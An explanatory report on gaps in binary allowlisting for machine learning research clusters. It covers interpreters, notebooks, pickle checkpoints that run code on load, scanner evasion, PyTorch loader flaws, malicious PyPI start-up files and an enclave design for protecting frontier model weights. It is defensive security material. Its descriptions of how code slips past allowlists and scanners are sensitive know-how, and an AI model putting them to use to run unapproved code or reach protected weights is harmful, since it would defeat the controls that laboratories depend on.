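# Interpreters, notebooks and dynamic research code as a gap in binary allowlisting

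## What binary allowlisting checks and why interpreted code gets past it

Binary allowlisting is a security rule under which a computer runs only the program files on an approved list. Antivirus software traditionally does the opposite, blocking known malicious programs and letting the rest run. An allowlist blocks every program that an administrator hasn't approved, including harmless ones and malware that no one has seen before.

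The rule has an old and well-documented gap. An interpreter, such as Python or PowerShell, is a program that reads instructions from a file, a keyboard or a network connection and carries them out. Once an administrator approves an interpreter, the rule also allows every instruction that reaches it. This hardly matters in an accounts department, where the administrator can leave Python off the list. In machine learning it affects most of the work, because researchers write their experiments in Python and change them many times a day. They try out fragments in notebooks, which are documents made up of small blocks of code, called cells, that run one at a time. They also use libraries that compile new machine code for the graphics processor while a job is running. All of this is dynamic code, meaning code that did not exist as an approved file when the program started.

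The gap is most serious on machines that can read the weights of a frontier AI model, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run it. A laboratory could have a working allowlist on those machines and still have almost no control over the research code they run.

### How an allowlist decides

On Linux, a program starts when a running process uses the execve system call to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to load and execute a file. The kernel opens the file, recognises its format, maps its machine code into memory, marks that memory as executable and jumps to the first instruction. Shared libraries, the ready-made components that most programs depend on, are then loaded in a similar way.

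An allowlist adds a check to this sequence. On Linux, one option is Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a kernel security module. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, the kernel triggers the check at execve and its variant execveat, at mmap (which maps a file into memory) and at mprotect (which changes what a program may do with memory it already holds). If the policy does not allow the file, the call fails and the code does not run. IPE also has a permissive mode, which is useful for trials, but a machine left in that mode has no allowlist in practice because the kernel logs violations without blocking them.

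An allowlist needs some way to recognise a file. AppLocker, an older Windows allowlisting system, can identify a file by its hash, publisher or path, according to Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker Rules*.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single byte of the file changes it. Hash rules are therefore the most exact, but they are also the most work to maintain because an administrator has to update the rule at every new release, as Microsoft's *Select the types of rules to create* warns. A publisher rule accepts files that carry a particular organisation's digital signature, and the administrator can narrow it to one product or version. It keeps working after routine updates but applies only to signed files. Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* ranks it as easier to maintain than a hash rule and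 more secure than a path rule. A path rule accepts any file in a given location, so anyone with permission to write to an approved folder can approve their own program. According to Microsoft, the Australian government's cyber security centre accepts all three methods but attaches a condition about file permissions to path rules.

Shared libraries need their own rules, and AppLocker does not check these libraries by default. An administrator can turn checking on, but Microsoft cautions that users may then notice slower performance. This setting matters more to Python researchers than to most people because much of the software they use consists of compiled libraries.

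None of these choices helps with interpreted code. A hash rule can verify that the Python interpreter on a machine is identical to the one the security team reviewed, but it doesn't check the code that the interpreter then runs.

### Direct and indirect execution

A Python script is a plain text file, but a researcher can run it by its own name, in which case the kernel receives an execve request for the script itself. The kernel checks the script against the allowlist and blocks it if it isn't approved. If it is approved, the kernel acts on the script's first line, which names the interpreter to use.

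If the researcher instead starts Python and passes it the same script, the execve request is for Python, which is on the list, so the check passes. Python then reads the script as it would read a dataset or a configuration file. The Linux kernel documentation describes scripts run this way as "merely text files that are read". The script's instructions and their effect are the same as when it is executed directly, but the allowlist check has covered only the interpreter.

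Checking every read instead would not help much. A read request doesn't indicate whether a file contains code or data, so the security team would have to approve every dataset, log and settings file that Python opens. Even then, the check could miss commands typed at a prompt and notebook cells sent over a network connection, because these may never be saved as files. IPE also cannot verify machine code that a program generates while it runs, by just-in-time (JIT) compilation, because there is no approved original to compare it with.

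Vendors are fairly open about this gap. Microsoft states it most plainly in *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*, a guide to the Windows system now called App Control for Business. If a policy allows a script host (Microsoft's term for an interpreter) that does not support script enforcement, "then you implicitly allow all scripts run through that host". Microsoft gives many third-party Java and Python engines as examples, and tells customers to ask the vendor whether a given engine supports it.

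VMware ESXi, which runs many virtual machines on one physical server, has the same gap. One of its settings restricts the host to installed binaries, but customers who enabled both that setting and Secure Boot found that unsigned Python scripts still ran. Broadcom's support note *execInstalledOnly Not Preventing Script Execution on ESXi* confirms that the limitation applies to versions up to and including 8.x and that ESXi has no built-in way to stop such scripts. Broadcom recommends several hardening steps but says they will not prevent the scripts from running either.

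Some interpreters avoid this gap by checking with the operating system whether a script is approved before they run it. Microsoft calls these interpreters "enlightened". PowerShell, the main Windows example, blocks the script, runs it, or runs it with reduced powers, depending on the operating system's answer under the current policy. Linux now offers a comparable check, but it has no effect in an existing interpreter until someone adds the call to the interpreter's code.

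A weakness of relying on cooperation is that the interpreter must enforce the policy itself. Microsoft notes that Windows may log a script as "blocked" when the script host has not completely stopped it, so an auditor who reads only the log could be misled. In March 2026, Microsoft presented a new script enforcement model with consistent behaviour across script hosts, but it can only help with interpreters that take part.

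Other products monitor the script files from outside. AppLocker's script rules cover PowerShell, batch, VBScript and JavaScript files, but not Python files. Carbon Black App Control, a commercial allowlisting product, can track Python files, but only after an administrator enables the relevant rule, according to Broadcom's *App Control*. Broadcom's *CB Defense*, which covers a sister product, deals with customers who had approved the script host but found their scripts still blocked because the scripts needed separate permission. Two organisations could both report that they "allowlist Python" and have quite different protection. A rule that recognises script files also probably does little about code that arrives some other way.

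### Model weights and the five security levels

How much this matters depends on who is attacking and what they want. For AI laboratories, the usual reference is RAND (2024), the American research organisation's study of how to protect model weights from theft. It concentrates on weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about developing a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

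RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system should be able to resist. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should resist | One software rule that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers whose attacks are completely untargeted | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it |
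| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Track all installed software and block what is known to be a problem |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Strict application allowlisting |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Take software only from in-house developers or an extremely reliable source |

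At SL3, a program may run unless someone has blocked it, but at SL4 only trusted applications may run on devices with access, and a new one needs a thorough security review first. RAND makes an exception where "an important business need exists". That exception could cover a lot in a machine learning laboratory, where Python is an obvious business need.

RAND notes that popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages, and that securing them or building an in-house replacement would take a very significant effort. This concerns whether a platform should be on the allowlist. The entry does not address the scripts that an approved platform would run, so a laboratory could satisfy its wording and still leave the interpreter gap open.

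There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the entry. First, RAND based the levels on the literature and interviews with 32 experts, and offers them for calibration, not as a certification standard. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would greatly reduce productivity, which surely include strict allowlisting of research software. Second, allowlisting addresses only part of the problem. RAND counts 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and running unauthorised code is only one of those categories. Even that category includes living off the land, which means attacking with legitimate tools already on the machine. Effort in one category does not make up for a weakness in another, so a perfect allowlist would still leave bribery, stolen credentials and break-ins to deal with.

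### Scripts in the official controls

Many American organisations work from SP 800-53, the control catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control on authorised software, CM-7(5), requires an organisation to identify its authorised programs, apply a "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy" to their execution, and review the list at an interval it chooses. The control is in NIST's moderate and high baselines, according to STIGViewer's *Authorized Software — Allow-by-exception*.

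NIST's explanatory discussion of CM-7(5) is reproduced in full in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It states that an organisation may break its software down and monitor it at different levels of detail, and it lists applications, application modules, scripts, system processes, drivers and dynamic link libraries. NIST therefore counts scripts as software that an organisation can authorise, but the word "may" makes that level of detail optional. An organisation that lists the Python interpreter and none of the scripts has an arguable case that it complies. Anyone assessing a claim of compliance should ask which level of detail the list uses.

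The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit whose safeguards many companies follow, avoids the ambiguity by splitting allowlisting into separate safeguards. Its Controls Assessment Specification covers authorised scripts in safeguard 2.7, which it assigns to implementation group 3, the most demanding of three, so organisations in the lower groups can skip it.

### What the laboratories have said

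In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists binary allowlisting among the new measures. Together with software that detects and responds to attacks on individual devices, the allowlist "blocks execution of less sophisticated malware on Anthropic devices".

That modest claim fits the attackers the company had in mind. The standard covers hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, sophisticated insiders and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. This corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3, a level at which RAND does not yet ask for strict allowlisting. It would be unfair to fault the measure for failing to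 stop an intelligence agency, and wrong to cite it as evidence that such an agency would fail.

Anthropic presents binary allowlisting as a defence against the compromise of employee devices, such as laptops and phones. It describes other controls for the environments that hold model weights. It limits the rate at which data can leave them, so that copying something as large as a set of weights is slow and conspicuous. An employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time. These controls do not depend on recognising bad code, so a malicious script running inside an approved interpreter would still have to get past them. However, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls as work still to do.

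A laptop allowlist helps protect the weights to some extent, since a researcher's stolen session is one plausible way to reach them. But it can't control which code runs on the cluster once that session is open. When a company reports that it has "implemented allowlisting", it is easy to confuse protection on laptops with control over what runs on the cluster.

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues focuses on the attackers whom Anthropic had set aside. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants laboratories to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. According to the draft, these contributions do not imply endorsement, so it shows what security staff at the laboratories have been discussing without committing their employers.

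### Three families of response

For most organisations, the simplest answer is to block the interpreter. Microsoft recommends this for PowerShell and several other legitimate tools that attackers can use to get round application control, unless the business absolutely needs them. A laboratory that blocked Python could do very little research. The remaining options fall into three groups.

One way to close the gap is to approve the scripts as well as the interpreter. The interpreter can work with the operating system to enforce this, or engineers can package a program with its scripts and libraries and sign the whole package as one release. This is the most direct fix, but it takes the most time because every change needs a new approval. It suits code that changes weekly, such as the service that answers users' requests, far better than code that changes every ten minutes.

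Another approach is to let unapproved code run but confine it. A sandbox limits which files, networks and system functions the code can reach, so the security team doesn't have to know in advance what a script will do. Researchers keep most of their speed. The protection depends on how strong the sandbox is and how little of value is inside it.

The third family keeps the weights away from such code. An unreviewed notebook cannot copy the weights if its machine has no path to them. Thiergart and colleagues combine this with the other two families. They put the weights in isolated enclaves that run only tested and signed code and prohibit interactive coding environments, and they send unreviewed experiments to confined machines elsewhere on the network. The burden falls mostly on researchers who need direct access to the weights, for example to fine-tune a model or study its internal workings,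 because they can no longer type a line of code and immediately see what it does.

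## Listing every way code can run on a research machine

A laboratory has to know what code runs on its machines before it can decide which code to approve and which to confine. Following one ordinary job from start to finish gives a much longer list than working from memory, which tends to stop at "Python scripts". Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on new examples) using PyTorch, the most common library for this work, on a shared Linux cluster that enforces an allowlist.

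### One fine-tuning job from login to graphics processor

When the researcher logs in, the machine starts a shell, an interpreter that reads and runs typed commands. Before it shows a prompt, the shell runs the commands in several start-up files, at least one of which is usually in the researcher's home folder. The researcher then submits a job script, which is also a text file, and a shell on one of the cluster's machines reads it and starts Python. So far the allowlist has checked the shell, the scheduling software and Python, but none of the text these programs read.

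Before Python runs the researcher's script, it processes start-up files in its library folders, and any installed package may have put one there. When the script imports PyTorch, Python reads hundreds of module files, most of them source code. Python keeps a translated copy of each source file, called bytecode, and by default it uses the copy if the source file's date and size match those recorded in the copy. A reviewer who reads only the source could therefore approve code that differs from what runs. The other modules are compiled libraries, which the allowlist can check in the same way as programs.

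Next the script reads its settings. A settings file often holds only numbers and names, but in some research frameworks it can also specify a Python class, which the framework imports and calls. Other frameworks use a Python file for the settings. Either way, someone who edits the settings can change which code runs. The script also loads a checkpoint, the file that stores the model's weights. If the library doesn't already include the model's architecture, the script may download Python files along with the weights.

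Large jobs that run on many machines at once create another way to run code, and it is easy to overlook. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, the library's distributed features accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checks. Anyone who can reach them over the network can run code with the privileges of the person who started the job. PyTorch intends these features for internal networks only and doesn't count this behaviour as a vulnerability, so there will be no patch.

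Finally, PyTorch may generate and compile kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor, while the job is under way.

| Route | What the allowlist checks | What it misses | Control that could cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell start-up files and job scripts | The shell | Every command in the text | Command logging; approved job templates |
| Python scripts and modules | The interpreter | Source files and cached bytecode | Cooperating interpreter; signed release |
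| Typed commands and notebook cells | The interpreter | All of the code, which may never be a file | Logging inside the interpreter; a ban on interactive sessions |
| Compiled libraries | The library file, if library checks are on | What the calling script does with it | Library rules tied to hashes |
| Package installation | The installer and any compiler | The package's own build script | Prebuilt packages from an internal mirror |
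| Interpreter start-up files | The interpreter | Code that runs before the researcher's script | Integrity checks on library folders |
| Settings files that name or contain code | The interpreter | The classes or expressions in the file | A strict format for settings; code review |
| Pickle checkpoints | The interpreter | Instructions in the checkpoint | Weights-only loading; safetensors |
| Model code from a hub | The interpreter | Python files that arrive with the model | Reviewed local copies |
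| Work sent between machines | The interpreter on each machine | Anything that arrives over the network | A closed network for each job |
| Kernels compiled during a job | The compiler, if it is a separate program | Machine code generated in memory or for the graphics processor | Kernels compiled and approved in advance |
| Installed system tools | The tool | The purpose it serves | Limits on who may run it |

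No single control covers every row. For example, a signed release could cover the scripts and modules, but if its program loads an unsafe checkpoint, new code comes in after the signature check.

### Why loading a checkpoint can run a program

By default, a PyTorch checkpoint contains a program as well as inert numbers, though most people think of a checkpoint as data. The program is a file written with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the checkpoint as a ZIP archive in which a folder holds the raw numbers and a separate pickle file holds the structure around them.

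*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how pickle works. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Some instructions create simple values, such as true or false. Others import a function or class by name, or call it with arguments from the file. The format allows this because some objects are awkward to store as plain values. The class of such an object can name a function that rebuilds it, and pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the file. Python calls the function when someone loads the file.

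In a normal checkpoint that function might rebuild a tensor, the array of numbers that holds part of the model, but in a malicious one it might pass a command to the operating system. Ordinary pickle loading calls either one, so the command runs while the file is loading, before the researcher has used the model. The operating system's allowlist treats the load as Python reading a file.

People have known about this danger since at least 2011, but pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues studied repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found that 44.9% contained pickle models in March 2025. About 21% of models came only as pickle, including more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

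Hugging Face and others scan for malicious files by checking them against a list of functions known to be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues built two models with hidden malicious code that got past two leading scanners. One used functions that were missing from the lists, and the other called a listed function indirectly. Hugging Face's scanner also flagged a harmless language model with over a million downloads. A scanner is worth running because it takes researchers almost no effort, but a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe.

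Attackers can also plant code in formats other than pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists joblib, dill, NumPy, HDF5 and ONNX among them. Kellas and colleagues are less worried about ONNX, for which they know of no real attacks.

A frontier laboratory's own checkpoints can carry code just as downloaded ones can, so the problem remains even if the laboratory trains its own models and rarely downloads anyone else's. If a researcher writes a checkpoint on a machine that runs unreviewed code, and an approved program later loads it next to the protected weights, any code in the checkpoint crosses the boundary with it.

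### Weights-only loading and the 2025 flaw

PyTorch's main defence is a restricted reader for pickle files. In weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, the reader calls only the functions it needs to rebuild tensors and a few basic types, and it can't import anything else while it loads. This is also an allowlist, but of functions inside the interpreter.

The default is easy to turn off. If a checkpoint needs a function that isn't on the list, loading stops with an error message, and the user can either add the function to the list or switch the restriction off. According to the message, switching it off will probably work but "can result in arbitrary code execution". A researcher with a deadline is likely to switch it off anyway.

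Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-processing library, disables the restriction for its users because its models need functions outside the list. They also checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 15.4% of these, at least one model would not load in weights-only mode, and people had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. In response, they built PickleBall, a tool that works out from a library's source code which functions its models need. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

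An administrator can set an environment variable that forces weights-only mode on every PyTorch load, even where the code turns that mode off. This seems a sensible default for a research cluster. The main drawback is that engineers would have to re-save, in a simpler form, any old checkpoints that store a whole model object. The variable protects an honest researcher from a harmful file, but a malicious script can change the variable or use pickle directly.

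Weights-only mode has also had flaws. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025), a talk by two Alibaba Cloud engineers at the DEF CON security conference, described how they broke it. They noticed that the weights-only loader also accepted TorchScript, a different PyTorch format that stores a model's code together with its weights. The loader restricted pickle instructions but passed TorchScript files to another reader. They studied what TorchScript could do until they found a way to run commands on the machine that loaded the file.

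The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32434 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. Weights-only mode was optional in the affected versions, so the flaw defeated the protection of users who had followed security advice and turned it on.

In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added a warning to *Serialization semantics* that weights-only loading might still allow memory corruption, in which a malformed file overwrites parts of the program's memory. A flaw of that kind became public three months later. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* records that a crafted checkpoint loaded in weights-only mode could corrupt memory and potentially run code, and that version 2.10.0 fixed this. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

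Weights-only loading is still useful despite its two serious flaws, because an attacker now needs a new bug, whereas a few ordinary pickle instructions used to be enough. But an inventory should record each machine's PyTorch version as well as its loading mode, since many machines that used weights-only loading in early 2025 were vulnerable.

### Safetensors and model code from a hub

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file stores the weight values and the labels needed to arrange them, so the program loading it has no functions to look up or call. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has passed independent security audits. According to PyTorch's policy, safetensors is the safest format but also the most limited. For example, a training checkpoint that also contains Python objects needs another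 place to store them.

That seems a minor drawback for the weights themselves. A laboratory could require safetensors for any checkpoint that moves towards the protected weights, and allow weights-only loading elsewhere. It should also check which file its programs open, because people who convert a model often leave the old pickle version beside the new one. Hugging Face repositories with both formats get 1.7 billion downloads a month.

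A model with safe weights can still come with unsafe code. Transformers, Hugging Face's main Python library, lets a repository include Python files that define a new architecture. It runs them only if the researcher sets the trust_remote_code option. The library then downloads and imports the files, and their code can use every file, network connection and password that the researcher's job can reach. The repository's owner can also change the files later, and the next job may use the new version unless the researcher has specified an exact revision.

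PyTorch recommends that developers distribute weights and code separately, and that users check who wrote the code. An engineer at a laboratory could copy the model's Python files into the internal code repository, review them there and leave the option off. This delays the first experiment with a new architecture, but later experiments with that architecture can reuse the reviewed copy, even with new weights.

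### Packages that run code before anyone imports them

Researchers get most of their Python packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a site where anyone can publish. A package can come as source code, in which case installing it runs its author's build script. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) records an example from October 2026, in which a package named to resemble another ran harmful code during installation.

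Packages also come ready-built, in a format called a wheel. The installer copies a wheel's files into place without running a build script, so an administrator can prevent packages from running code during installation by accepting only wheels. Some research packages exist only as source, so engineers have to build them on a separate machine.

A wheel can still add a file that runs code when Python starts. Files ending in .pth in Python's library folders were originally meant to list other places to find modules, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import statement. Python also automatically imports a module called sitecustomize if it exists. Developers use both for legitimate purposes, such as measuring how much of a program their tests cover.

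Code in a start-up file runs in every Python program that uses the same library folder. If an approved program shares that folder with a researcher's experiments, a package installed for one experiment will run inside the approved program too. The simplest precaution is to give approved programs their own library folder that researchers can't write to.

### Three compromises in 2026

Attackers used these start-up routes at least three times in 2026, each time through a genuine package for AI developers.

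The first was LiteLLM, which gives programs a single way to call models from many providers. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner they had already compromised. *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of a malicious .pth file in one version, which ran whenever Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Hnyk also found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious releases.

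Luck played a large part in the discovery. Callum McMahon, at the AI company FutureSearch, was testing a plug-in for a code editor when his machine ran out of memory. LiteLLM had been installed as a dependency of a dependency. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new copy of Python, which read the start-up file and started another copy, and so on. This was a mistake by the attackers, and without it the malware could have gone unnoticed for longer.

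LiteLLM was hit again on 21 October. This time the project's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0 (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). In May, someone at LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but never cancelled the key, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. An attacker eventually used the key to get into LiteLLM's code repositories, then used stolen tokens both to submit the release and to approve it (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*).

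Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found a credential stealer in a .pth file and a backdoor in sitecustomize, both of which ran every time Python started. The compromised package was on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000.

In November attackers hijacked the Agent Framework package of a much larger publisher, Microsoft. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reports that two malicious versions were released in roughly half an hour. They too ran every time Python started. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says their targets included passwords and keys for Microsoft's cloud and for automated build systems.

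These attackers were after credentials, and nothing in the reports suggests that they were looking for model weights. But the stolen credentials could still lead to weights. The October malware collected keys for cloud accounts and computing clusters, and within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was checking which of Amazon's AI models the stolen accounts could use.

The October case also shows the risk of approving code by signature. A rule that trusted LiteLLM's official releases would have accepted version 1.107.0. A list of exact hashes would have rejected it, provided that nobody added the new version to the list that afternoon. An internal mirror that waits a few days before offering new versions would also have kept it out, but the delay would hold back urgent security fixes unless someone could make exceptions.

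### Building the inventory from logs

Program launches are the easiest place to start. Linux can record every execve call, along with the user, the arguments and the calling process. An allowlist in permissive mode also logs violations. The security team should collect these records for several weeks, long enough to include a full training run and a software release.

The team can then sort the Python starts by what followed the word "python": a script, an installed module, a line of code or nothing, which usually means an interactive session. This gives an early idea of which controls are practical. If most starts on a machine that reads weights run the same few scripts, signing those scripts is realistic. If they run home-folder files that change every day, the work has to move elsewhere or the machine can't have a strict allowlist.

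Download logs from the package mirror show which packages and versions arrived, and whether they came as source or as wheels. Each installed package normally has a list of its files, so a script can search the library folders for start-up files and report any that belong to no package. For checkpoints, PyTorch has a function that lists what a file would call beyond the default allowlist, without loading the file, though it can miss types created only during loading. *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to PyTorch developers by mikaylagawarecki, recommends TorchFix, a tool that finds code that loads a checkpoint without stating the mode.

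Since version 3.8, Python has also had audit hooks, which call a logging function when a program imports a module, compiles text as code or looks up a function for pickle. The resulting logs cover much of what the operating system's log leaves out. However, the hook runs inside the program it monitors, so malicious code may be able to interfere with it. The logs are good evidence of what honest researchers do, but a log with no sign of an attack is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

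Even a careful inventory tends to miss code that runs without starting a new program. A notebook server may appear in the log once and then run cells for weeks. PyTorch's data-loading workers on Linux are normally copies of a running process, so they make no execve call. When Python runs code from a start-up file, the log entry looks like any other Python start, and work that arrives from another machine may leave only a network record. A list of installed packages can also mislead, because malware may remain after someone removes the package it came in. After the March compromise, Datadog Security Labs told defenders to look for lasting changes to the machine and for outbound traffic, as well as for the package itself.

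The weeks of logging will probably also miss rare events, such as a recovery script that runs twice a year or an old checkpoint that someone reopens to reproduce a result. Teams often discover these only when enforcement begins and something breaks, so it makes sense to ask researchers about them first.

Logs also record only the routes people have used, while an attacker can choose one nobody has. Many Linux machines come with Perl, and some debuggers and text editors contain their own Python interpreter. The team therefore needs to search each machine's disk for programs that can run code and remove the ones that no job needs.

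## Separating frontier weights from everyday experiments

An inventory usually turns up far more code than anyone could review. How much of it needs approval depends mainly on where it runs. If every research machine can read the frontier weights, any script on any of them could be used to steal the weights. The strictest rules can be limited to a few machines if only those machines have access.

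Suppose a laboratory has 300 researchers who each run 20 new versions of a script a day. That makes 6,000 pieces of code to approve daily, which is too many to be practical. If only 2% of the runs need the frontier weights, the number falls to 120, and many of those will be the same few programs with different settings. A laboratory can find its actual percentage in its logs, and should do so before choosing how to approve code, because a method that works for 120 runs a day may be useless for 6,000.

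### The design in the SL5 Task Force's draft

Thiergart and colleagues set out one such separation in their draft standard for SL5. The draft is only version 0.1, and its six authors expect to change it significantly. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Government specialists, data centre operators and the laboratories' security staff contributed to the draft. This first version concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its main guidance on research code is only two paragraphs long, so a laboratory would have to work out much of the detail itself.

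The outer layer of the design is a wide research network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can join several sites, including offices, over encrypted links. It contains the weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines with direct access to "covered" models, which the laboratory has judged capable enough to need SL5 protection. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no network link to any other enclave.

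Researchers working in an enclave can't use a notebook or a Python prompt, because all code there must be tested and signed before it runs, and nobody can test or sign a command that hasn't been typed yet.

The rest of the network is the research environment. Experiments that have not had full human review can run there on confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. Other software in this zone follows allowlisting principles, though the laboratory may relax them for speed.

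Thiergart and colleagues had automated research particularly in mind. A covered model inside an enclave can design an experiment, but the experiment runs outside, where its code has no direct access to the model's weights. They also suggest that the covered model could send out only a high-level plan for a less capable model outside to follow, which would reduce the data crossing the boundary.

Even the looser zone would feel very strict to most researchers. All its hardware and access points must be in physically hardened rooms, with no wireless devices or video calls. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Outside data, including code that a model might read, must first be screened in a staging area. Researchers who now install a package from home in ten seconds would have to work on site and wait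 for the package to be screened.

### Sorting the work

Jobs should be sorted by what they read rather than by team name, because one "evaluation" project may only send prompts to a model while another retrains it. Thiergart and colleagues assign training, inference (running a trained model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to the enclaves when the work needs direct access to covered weights, and keep systems that don't need such access outside. The table applies that rule to typical research work.

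| Work | Direct access to frontier weights? | Where it would run | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training small models | No | Research environment | A small model may turn out to be dangerous |
| Data processing | Usually not | Research environment, after screening | A frontier model that filters or writes the data stays in an enclave |
| Frontier training | Yes | Enclave | Training across several sites may be impossible |
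| Fine-tuning a frontier model | Yes | Enclave | The new copy needs the same protection |
| Evaluation with prompts and answers | No | Test program outside, model in an enclave | Long answers use up the output limit |
| Evaluation that retrains the model or reads its internal state | Yes | Enclave | The test code needs approval |
| Interpretability on a frontier model | Yes | Enclave | Researchers want to write code as they go |
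| Interpretability on a small model | No | Research environment | The findings may not apply to the large model |

Evaluation is the easiest work to split. Most tests only need to send the model a question and score the answer, and the draft allows this access across the boundary. Researchers can change the test program every hour without approval. But an evaluator who wants to know what a thief could do with the model may need to fine-tune it first, for example to remove its refusals, and that work belongs in an enclave.

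The laboratory decides which models are covered, so it could greatly reduce its burden by setting a high threshold. Reviewers should ask for the list of covered models and check it for missing copies. Checkpoints saved partway through training and compressed versions are easy to forget. RAND warns that models compressed to four bits per weight still perform decently, so a compressed copy in the research environment could undo much of the separation.

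RAND's 2024 study is less useful for the looser zone because it covered research on trained large-scale models and mostly left out research on smaller ones, where much of the unreviewed code would run.

### From experiment to enclave

Thiergart and colleagues require code to be tested and signed before it enters an enclave, but they don't describe every step of the process. It could plausibly begin with a researcher who has an idea for a better fine-tuning method.

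The researcher tries the idea on a small model in the research environment, using notebooks and rewriting the code as often as necessary. Most ideas probably fail there, and their code never needs approval, which saves most of the reviewing effort.

If the idea works, an engineer adds it to the program that fine-tunes models in the enclave. The addition is usually much shorter than the experiment because it leaves out the plots and abandoned variants. The engineer can test the program outside the enclave on a model with the same structure as the frontier model but random weights, so a thief who stole it would not get a trained model. The test will catch crashes and mismatched array sizes, but it can't show whether the method improves the real model.

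Reviewers then check and sign the program before it enters the enclave. They should build it from the source code themselves, because a ready-made software environment or a pickle checkpoint from the experiment could bring in unreviewed code. After the run, the researcher gets a summary within the output limit, such as test scores and a graph of the training error.

The delay becomes a problem when a result is unexpected. On an ordinary cluster, the researcher would open a prompt and investigate. Under the enclave rules, they have to decide what to measure, write code for it and go through approval again. At SL4, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours between proposing and submitting a change to the code that gives access to the weights, so that several people have a chance to notice something malicious. If that delay applied to every change, fixing a bug in five attempts would take a working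 week instead of an afternoon.

Engineers can avoid some of these trips by writing programs that record more than they expect to need and accept a range of settings as plain data. A researcher could then change the learning rate or examine a different layer without a new approval. But too much flexibility can make such a program unsafe. RAND gives the example of harmless-looking code that returns a single weight on request, which someone could run repeatedly until they had all the weights. A program that lets users supply any formula for the training error has a similar weakness. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a program could reveal over thousands of runs as well as in one.

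### Interpretability and effects of scale

Interpretability research fits the design worst. A researcher might record the signals inside a model as it processes a sentence, notice something odd, alter a few signals and see how the output changes. Each line of code depends on the result of the last. RAND noted in 2024 that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, which none of the interfaces RAND recommended at SL3 would allow.

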